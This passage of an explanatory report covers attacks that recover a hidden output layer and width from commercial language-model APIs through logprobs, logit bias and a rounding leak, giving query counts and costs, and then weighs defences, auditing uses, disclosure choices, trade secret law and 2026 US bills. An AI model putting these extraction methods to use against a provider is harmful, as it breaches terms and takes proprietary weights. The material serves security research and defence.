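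Weaker limits preserve more of these uses but protect less. Carlini and colleagues tested how well an attacker could reconstruct logits under several sets of API rules.

| What the API allows | Queries per logit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs and a free choice of bias | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| One logprob and a bias of either 0 or −1 | 1 | 6 bits |
| No logprobs, but a free choice of bias | 3.7 | 18 bits |

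They thought the second set of rules was stricter than any provider would adopt, but it still let an attacker recover every logit to 6 bits of precision, which is less than two decimal digits. The attacker would need more queries to make up for the low precision.

A provider could also replace the bias with a block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not promote them. Carlini and colleagues expected this to stop the attack. The later work on rankings shows that whether it does depends on how many tokens a customer may ban. With no limit, a customer can uncover the full ranking from the top down, and Finlayson and colleagues have computed an approximate W from full rankings. If the provider allows at most 300 banned tokens per request, which was OpenAI's limit for the logit bias, the customer can see only about the first 300 places, far fewer than the width of any OpenAI model in the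 2024 experiments. But a block-list can't make a token more likely, so customers can't use it to imitate fine-tuning.

A provider can also allow either the bias or logprobs in a request, but not both. According to Carlini and colleagues, this makes the attack ten times more expensive. At that rate, extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $20,000 instead of $2,000, which a company could still afford. OpenAI's change of March 2024 has much the same effect but still lets customers use the two options together.

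Finlayson and colleagues similarly estimated that finding the output subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without them. At the lower query rate that Carlini and colleagues achieved, the cost without logprobs would be about $7,600.

Only one person has to pay this cost, because anyone can use a published subspace until W changes. A provider that restricts its API after such a leak would therefore also have to change W.

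### A leak through rounding

In October 2026, Chen and Gong described another weakness of hiding the logprobs. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities or, in exact arithmetic, the token the model chooses under any bias, so customers should not be able to learn the constant.

However, computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.04 to 9.51 gives 9.55, but adding it to 95.1 gives 95.1 again. Whether a small bias has any effect therefore depends on the size of the logit. Chen and Gong showed that a customer who sees only the chosen tokens can use this to work out the original logits exactly.

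They tested the method on Qwen3-0.6B with three common programs for running language models. With each program, it recovered the exact logits of two tokens for all 128 test prompts, using an average of about 118 requests per prompt. They then combined it with the slow method described above to extract the whole output matrix of a tiny model, TinyStories-260K, up to the transformation G. The result included the average row of W, which logprobs alone do not reveal.

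This took about 1.4 million token choices for a model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64. The slow method accounted for about 98% of them, at roughly 27 choices per logit. At that rate, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 would take about 11 billion choices. The rounding leak adds little to that total, but it reveals only one number per prompt and one row of averages.

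Chen and Gong used only open models on their own machines. The method requires the logits for a prompt to be identical across requests. When they changed the number of requests that the computer processed together, the logits shifted slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs changed. A commercial server that varies how it groups requests would be a harder target.

The remedy imposes almost no burden. The provider subtracts the largest logit from all the others before it adds the bias, so that sets of logits that differ only by a constant become identical. In a controlled test, this removed all 2,578 differences in token choice that had revealed the constant, while subtracting after adding the bias removed none. The remedy also left the model's choice of token unchanged under all 9,216 random biases tested. It doesn't prevent the slow method from recovering the gaps between logits, so W remains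 exposed except for its average row.

### Rate limits and suspicious queries

A provider could keep logit bias but limit how many times a customer may use it on the same prompt. The rank of a table of logits cannot exceed the number of tokens it covers. If customers can make 200 biased requests per prompt and each reveals five logits, they see at most 1,000 logits per prompt and cannot use the rank to distinguish between models wider than 1,000.

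Carlini and colleagues point out several problems with this limit. The provider can't base it on the model's real width, because customers could then infer the width from the limit. The provider also has to keep a record of every customer's requests. Someone with many accounts could divide the work among them, so the provider would have to pool all its customers' records, which puts their privacy at risk. Attackers do use multiple accounts; Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent ones in the campaigns to imitate Claude.

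Providers can instead look for suspicious patterns and block only the customers who produce them. Researchers have proposed such detectors against earlier forms of model stealing, but Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often evade them. A detector could also block legitimate users. For example, Chauvin and colleagues' auditing method repeatedly sends the letter "x" and requests a single token with its logprobs, which may look much like the start of an attack.

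### Adding noise

Noise makes each answer slightly wrong, so the answers no longer fit exactly into d dimensions. In Khilar's toy model, the width could still be recovered at every level of noise, but the error in W grew in proportion to the noise. Boyle and colleagues got a different result on Mistral-7B, a real model with a width of 4,096. They collected answers to 10,000 random prompts and added a fixed amount to a randomly chosen half of the logits in each answer.

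With noise of 0.1 added, the singular values still dropped clearly after the 4,096th. At 0.5 only a bend in the curve remained, and at 1.0 there was no visible sign of the width. The difference is probably because some directions in a real model are very faint, like the 11 that were missing from GPT-2 Small, and the noise hides those first. A toy model may have no such directions.

Simple noise fails. If the provider draws new noise for every request, an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the answers. In Boyle and colleagues' tests, about 40 repetitions were enough to weaken this protection. Using the same noise for every prompt also fails because it adds at most one dimension to the space the outputs span. Boyle and colleagues also tried sorting the noise to keep the tokens in their original order, which should have preserved the quality of the text. But the sorted noise revealed the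 model's width even without the logits, since the order of the tokens carries much of the same information.

The proposed solution is to calculate the noise from the hidden state and a secret key. The same prompt then always gets the same noise, so averaging repeated responses doesn't remove it, while different prompts get unrelated noise. In the best version, the provider first applies the softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)), to a rescaled copy of the logits. Softplus barely changes large positive numbers and squeezes negative ones towards zero, without changing the order of the tokens. This makes noise added afterwards less likely to displace the top tokens.

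The table shows the effect on Mistral-7B. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the fourth column gives the average share of probability that moved to different tokens.

| Change to the logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Probability moved | Hides the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.40 | 0% | no |
| Random noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 3.58 | 14% | yes |
| 3 added to a tenth of tokens | 44.8% | 6.43 | 47% | yes |
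| Softplus only | 57.8% | 3.26 | 48% | no |
| Softplus, then random noise on a quarter of tokens | 56.6% | 3.37 | 50% | yes |

Softplus with noise worsens MMLU scores and perplexity very little. But these measures depend mostly on the top token, and the researchers generated the text for the perplexity test at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token. At an ordinary temperature, the altered probabilities would affect the text much more. The API still returns logprobs, but they lose much of their value because half of the probability has moved, and they would mislead customers who use them to measure the model's confidence.

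Noise also protects the width better than it protects W. The strongest directions of W should still stand out from moderate noise, so an attacker might get a rough copy of that part of the matrix.

### Changing the last layer

Carlini and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead make its model look wider than it is. The provider would add columns to W, at right angles to the existing ones, and extend each hidden state with random numbers. The toy model with four tokens has a width of two, and a third column with the entries 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and 0 would be at right angles to both of its columns. The logits would change by only about 0.01, but three answers would no longer fit into two dimensions. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

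This takes little compute and barely affects the text, but it only misleads an attacker about the width. The larger output subspace still contains the real one. If the provider draws the extra numbers at random for every request, an attacker could also average them away, as with other noise. Deriving them from the hidden state and a secret key would prevent that.

A more thorough change is to give the model an output layer without the rank limit. Carlini and colleagues describe one with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix would expand the hidden state to a list longer than the vocabulary, and the second would turn that list into logits. The second matrix alone would have more than v² weights, which is over 40 billion for gpt-oss-120b. Its current W has 579 million, and the whole model has 5.1 billion active weights. Each token would take roughly nine times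 as much arithmetic.

Finlayson and colleagues discuss, as a defence, models that read and write bytes instead of tokens. There are only 256 possible bytes, so the hidden state is longer than the list of logits, and the outputs can fill the whole logit space. Such models also avoid some of the problems that large vocabularies cause. But a provider would have to train a new model, which makes this the most expensive defence on their list. A company seems unlikely to do that only to protect W.

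### Altering answers to hinder imitation

The defences described so far protect a model's weights or width. Training a student model on the model's answers is a larger commercial threat, and other researchers try to make the answers less useful for that purpose.

In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply the logits by a trained matrix before the customer sees them. They train the matrix to keep the correct token likely while pushing a stand-in student model's updates in the wrong direction. When Qwen2.5-7B was the teacher, its score on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. The scores of students trained on its logits fell by 3.8 to 8.2 percentage points.

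The students did worse with the altered logits than with none, which makes the defence less effective than it looks. A student with 3 billion weights scored 49.4% when it learned only from the worked answers in the dataset. The original logits raised this to between 50.8% and 52.6%, depending on the distillation method, and the altered ones lowered it to between 43.6% and 46.6%. A thief who noticed the problem could ignore the logits and score at most about three points lower than with the original logits, roughly the same drop the defence caused in the teacher's own score.

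The defence also does not prevent theft of the last layer. If M is the trained matrix, the customer sees M(Wh), which equals (MW)h. An attacker would recover MW instead of W, and the width would be unchanged.

In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address student models that learn from a teacher's written reasoning. They add a small trained component that adjusts the teacher's logits, which changes the words it writes. An older method, antidistillation sampling, uses a second model to recalculate the adjustment for every token. This older method sometimes makes the teacher switch languages or insert meaningless fragments, even when the final answer is right.

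On school mathematics problems, the student reached 50.8% accuracy under the older method and 47.7% under the new one, with the teacher's accuracy at 79% to 80%. The new method is also faster, reducing the teacher's output from 829 tokens a second to 708, compared with 465 for the older method.

Stronger settings of the new method weakened the teacher about as much as the student. The last column shows the results after the thief discarded the 20% of answers that the student's base model scored as least natural.

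| Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 89.7% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| 83.5% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| 79.2% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| 65.1% | 34.2% | 44.6% |

From the first row to the last, the teacher lost nearly 25 points and the student lost 21, or 12 with filtering. Every paying customer would get the weakened teacher, while a thief could recover part of the loss with a simple filter. Dao and colleagues did not test other countermeasures, such as having another model paraphrase the answers.

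### What customers and researchers lose without logprobs

Logprobs let developers measure a model's confidence from a single request. If an application uses a model to check whether an email is spam, the logprobs of "yes" and "no" show how close the decision was. Without them, the developer has to send the same prompt many times and count the answers. With 100 repetitions, an estimate of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points. A probability of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of repetitions to measure even roughly.

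Some customers lost part of this when OpenAI separated the bias from the logprobs. The customer who noticed the change on 3 March 2024 had been using large biases to limit the list of top logprobs to the tokens of interest. After the change, the list omitted any of those tokens that ranked too low. Returning 20 logprobs instead of five makes such omissions less common, but doesn't help someone who needs to compare unlikely answers.

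API restrictions prevent researchers from studying closed models the way they study open ones. Boyle et al. and Fang et al. both needed full lists of logits and worked with open-weight models. Only the providers can directly check whether these results hold for the largest commercial models.

How much auditors lose when a provider removes logprobs depends on what they want to find out. Chauvin and colleagues' text-only test detects changes to a model about as well as their logprob test and is still cheap, so without logprobs this kind of monitoring is more expensive but still practical. Zhang and colleagues' test of number formats has no text-only substitute, because it works on the logprobs themselves. A company that hides logprobs also makes it harder for customers to find out whether it has switched to a cheaper number format.

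## How developers weigh secrecy against openness

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described the model as a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, and details of the dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". Google likewise left the size and architecture of PaLM 2 out of its paper on that model.

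According to Carlini and colleagues, developers usually cite competition because large models are expensive to train, and safety because a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it. Both reasons concern the whole model, while the table shows how much of the information on OpenAI's list an outsider could get from the last layer alone.

| What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 | What the last layer of such a model reveals |
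|---|---|
| Architecture and size | the exact width, the type of normalization, a rough number of active weights |
| Hardware | nothing |
| Training compute | very little |
| Dataset | possibly which tokens were rare |
| Training method | possibly whether a later fine-tune changed W |

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight for every token of training text. To estimate the total, an outsider who knew the approximate number of active weights would still need to know how much text the developer used.

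Competition gives developers some reason to keep a model's width secret, because the width helps a rival estimate what the model costs to run. It gives them much less reason to hide the rest of the output layer. A rival trying to catch up would most want to know about the data and the training method, and the layer reveals almost nothing about either.

The safety argument for secrecy is weaker still. The most effective automated attacks on a model's safeguards calculate how each change to the prompt would affect the answer, which requires the weights of every layer. W supplies only the last step of that calculation. Carlini and colleagues write that knowing the layer makes a model "slightly" less of a black box and might help future attacks. This worry is reasonable, but nobody seems to have demonstrated such an attack.

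### Companies that publish W themselves

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to protect the last layers of their commercial models. Both also give away complete models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, and anyone who downloads one gets all its weights, including the output layer W.

If safety were the main reason for protecting the output matrix W, OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss weights would be hard to explain. Someone who has all of a model's weights can run any attack on them and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither detect this nor take the weights back. OpenAI accepted those risks, which are far greater than any known risk from a single matrix.

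The companies' behaviour makes more sense if they are protecting particular products. The W of gpt-oss-120b reveals very little about the W of GPT-4o, because separately trained models have different output subspaces. A developer also has no profit margin to hide on an open-weight model. Any hosting company can sell access to gpt-oss, so market prices already give a good idea of what it costs to run.

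### The case for leaving the leak open

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should treat the leak as a feature and leave it unfixed. Customers and auditors could use it to check, without access to the weights, whether a provider had changed its model without announcing it. Providers could use the output subspace to prove which model was theirs. Customers might also notice a change in width if a provider replaced its model with a smaller one.

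Finlayson and colleagues thought the harm to providers would be small. Knowing a model's width does not help competitors improve their own models. Cheaper access to full probabilities does help people imitate a model or reconstruct hidden prompts, but the researchers pointed out that both threats already existed and that their methods only made such attacks more efficient. They concluded that providers did not need to change their APIs.

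A provider could object that efficiency often determines whether a known threat matters. Knowing the subspace makes complete answers from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo about 24 times cheaper, and one person can find the subspace and share it with everyone else. Finlayson and colleagues make a similar point when discussing defences in the same paper. OpenAI appeared to be relying on complete answers being too slow to collect, and the paper shows that knowing the subspace makes collecting them feasible.

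Separate attacks can also be combined. An attacker who knows a model's subspace can obtain its output probabilities cheaply and could use them to train a student model or an inverter. A forger who knows the subspace can also produce outputs that pass the subspace test. As the subspace becomes easier to find, a match is therefore weaker evidence of where an output came from, which undermines one of the benefits that Finlayson and colleagues claim.

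So far, though, the combinations have achieved little. Student models learn most of a skill from text alone. PILS, the prompt-inversion method described above, relies on a model's outputs lying in a low-dimensional subspace, but an attacker can use PILS without first identifying that subspace. A stolen subspace also stops being useful when the provider changes W. The objection is therefore mainly about attacks that nobody has invented yet. Carlini and colleagues take that possibility seriously, since before 2024 nobody had extracted any precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer.

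Customers and auditors gain the most from the leak, while the provider bears nearly all the risk. Finlayson and colleagues expect the provider to gain trust in return, but it is unclear how much that trust is worth when most customers never look at logprobs. OpenAI and Google evidently treated the leak as a flaw.

### Two decisions about one number

The two research groups also made different choices about publishing their findings. Carlini and colleagues got permission before testing any model. They sent the paper to every company that might be affected and published only after defences were in place. They included the widths of the three deprecated models, which they considered harmless to disclose, but withheld those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request.

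Finlayson and colleagues collected their data from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI changed its API. They published the range they measured and their guess at the exact width. Their paper already mentions OpenAI's response to the other group, so neither group published its method while the cheapest form of the attack still worked at OpenAI.

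Carlini and colleagues justify publishing the method by arguing that the vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it. They cite the other group's independent discovery as evidence that malicious people would probably have found it too. This is a good reason to describe the method, since customers and providers need to know what an API reveals, but a weaker reason to publish one company's number, which doesn't help other providers defend themselves.

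Withholding the widths at OpenAI's request gave OpenAI little protection and was only a small loss to the researchers. If OpenAI's change of March 2024 made the attack about ten times more expensive, a competitor could still have measured the exact widths for about $2,000 and $8,000. The request may have mattered more as a condition of cooperation, because OpenAI also confirmed the results, which no outsider could have done.

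### What outsiders ask for and what they get

Researchers who study closed models would like full lists of probabilities, but public APIs return at most 20 per token. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with more third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI would choose these advisers, and the plan gives other researchers no access.

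Others have tried to pressure companies by comparing them publicly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest with 14.

Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category for information about the model itself. The basic indicator in this category covers the model's inputs and outputs, size, components and architecture. OpenAI scored zero even though it tells customers what kinds of input its models accept, so a company presumably has to disclose every item to get the point. OpenAI and Google, at least, had not changed their 2023 policy much by the end of 2025.

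The average fell partly because the indicators became stricter, so the scores are not fully comparable with those of earlier years. But companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two.

Publishing weights does not guarantee a good score. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Anyone can read the exact width and number of layers from their models' files, but the weights do not show where the training data came from or how people use the model.

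Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document each model's architecture and number of parameters, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. They must also provide information, including the architecture and number of parameters, to companies that build the model into their own products. Most open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

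The Act therefore entitles regulators to know the total number of weights in a mixture-of-experts model, which an attacker cannot get from W. But it does not require companies to publish the number, and it protects trade secrets in the documents they hand over. It also doesn't give anyone a right to W or to full probabilities. A customer who suspects that a provider has switched models still has no better way to check.

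### Can W be a trade secret?

No court appears to have decided whether weights calculated from a model's answers are a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires the owner to have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

W may not meet any of these conditions. A provider that knows its API exposes the layer and does nothing about it would struggle to claim that it took reasonable steps, so it has a legal reason to change the API even if the leak seems harmless. W's value is also doubtful because Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it, though a court could find the width more valuable because it gives some indication of costs. Once the method was public, anyone could have computed babbage's output matrix for $12, so a defendant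 could argue that competitors could readily discover it.

The Act also states that reverse engineering is not an improper means of learning a secret. Working out W from answers the provider has sold looks much like buying a product and taking it apart. Providers try to prevent this by contract. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers to reverse engineer its models. A customer who does so breaks the contract, but it is less clear whether the breach also makes the method improper under trade secret law, because a promise not to analyse a product is different from a promise to keep a secret.

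The EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits people to study and test a product they have lawfully obtained, unless they have a valid legal duty not to acquire the trade secret. A provider could argue that its terms of service create such a duty.

How someone collects the answers may matter as much as what they calculate from them. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's public website. A US appeals court held that taking data on that scale could be improper even though anyone was free to look up individual quotes. Extracting W also takes millions of requests, each of which may be ordinary. Opening accounts under false identities would further weaken a defendant's case, since the Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means.

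The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is poorly suited to model extraction through an API. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the law does not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to access, and a paying customer is entitled to the API's answers. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, considers both US laws probably insufficient against organized, state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale.

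A strict ban on reverse engineering would also apply to the audits that Finlayson and colleagues propose. A customer who computes the output subspace to check whether the provider has secretly changed the model does the same calculation as someone trying to steal the output layer. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by getting OpenAI's permission, but an auditor who suspects a provider of cheating may not want to alert it by asking.

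### American measures against extraction in 2026

After the imitation campaigns that developers reported in February 2026, US politicians began to treat model extraction as a matter of national security. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the main bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require the government to identify foreign entities that extract the capabilities of closed American models. According to Just Security, the government would publish a list of those responsible and consider adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would restrict trade with them. The president could also choose to block their property.

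The bill's introduction mentions weights and architectures among the things foreigners might take. But its definition of an attack, as introduced, covers only extraction intended to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The person must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that forbid such use. The table applies this definition to several ways of using the last layer.

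| Who extracts the layer, and why | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company, to build W into its own model in breach of the terms | Probably |
| A Chinese company, to estimate an American provider's costs | Doubtful, because it is not building or improving a model |
| An American company, to build W into its own model | No penalty, because the sanctions apply to foreign persons and entities |
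| A European researcher, to check which model an API serves | Probably not, for lack of the forbidden purpose |

The government could infer the purpose of requests from their volume, structure and timing, among other things. This could cause problems for auditors, whose requests may look very similar to a thief's. The Center for Data Innovation supports legislation in principle but finds this definition of an attack too broad because it relies heavily on companies' terms of service. A company could therefore widen or narrow the definition by rewriting its terms.

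The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it on 22 April, by 43 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June, Huizenga proposed attaching it to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

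The White House acted faster but imposed no penalties. In a memorandum of 23 April, its science office promised to share information with AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, develop defensive practices with them and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently begun to exchange information with one another, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Just Security notes that uncertainty about antitrust law limits how much competitors share. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation.

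Another bill, from 22 October, would have the standards agency NIST work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill went to the House science committee.

All these measures target people who train models on other models' answers, a practice known as distillation, and none singles out the last layer. Developers' own defences also focus mainly on distillation and may be having more effect than the law. In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited sources who saw the crackdown, together with new limits on chips, as a threat to Chinese developers' progress.

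### Between full secrecy and full openness

A provider could keep secrets such as W from its customers but share them with a trusted third party, as Finlayson and colleagues propose for the ellipse on which a model's outputs lie. The EU's system already works somewhat like this for architecture, because authorities can see facts that the public cannot. The arrangement is riskier for an ellipse than for a parameter count, because a leaked ellipse would let other people forge the model's outputs rather than just reveal one fact about the model.

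A provider could also return full probabilities only to auditors who sign a contract. The auditors could then use the subspace test to check for changes, and the provider would know whom to hold responsible for a leak. But a dishonest provider could serve the auditors one model and its customers another, so the auditors would have to send their requests through accounts the provider cannot link to them.

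The short rankings that Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2026 would let a provider identify its model to every customer without revealing W accurately. Unlike a watermark, they require no change to the model or to how it chooses words. But checking a ranking requires the true W, or a leaked copy alleged to be the true one. Ordinary customers have neither, so the method would help them only if someone with W checked rankings for them.

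The length of the list can also reveal the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues' cautious choice, a list as long as the model is wide, would disclose that number to every customer, though OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold it. A provider that wants to keep the width secret could pick a different length within the safe range, while one that cares mainly about protecting W could publish the width, as developers of open-weight models do.

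The need for secrecy can also expire. Carlini and colleagues named the widths of the deprecated models because they reasoned that doing so would no longer cause harm. The same reasoning would now apply to the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, which have passed their scheduled retirement date, but OpenAI does not appear to have published their widths.
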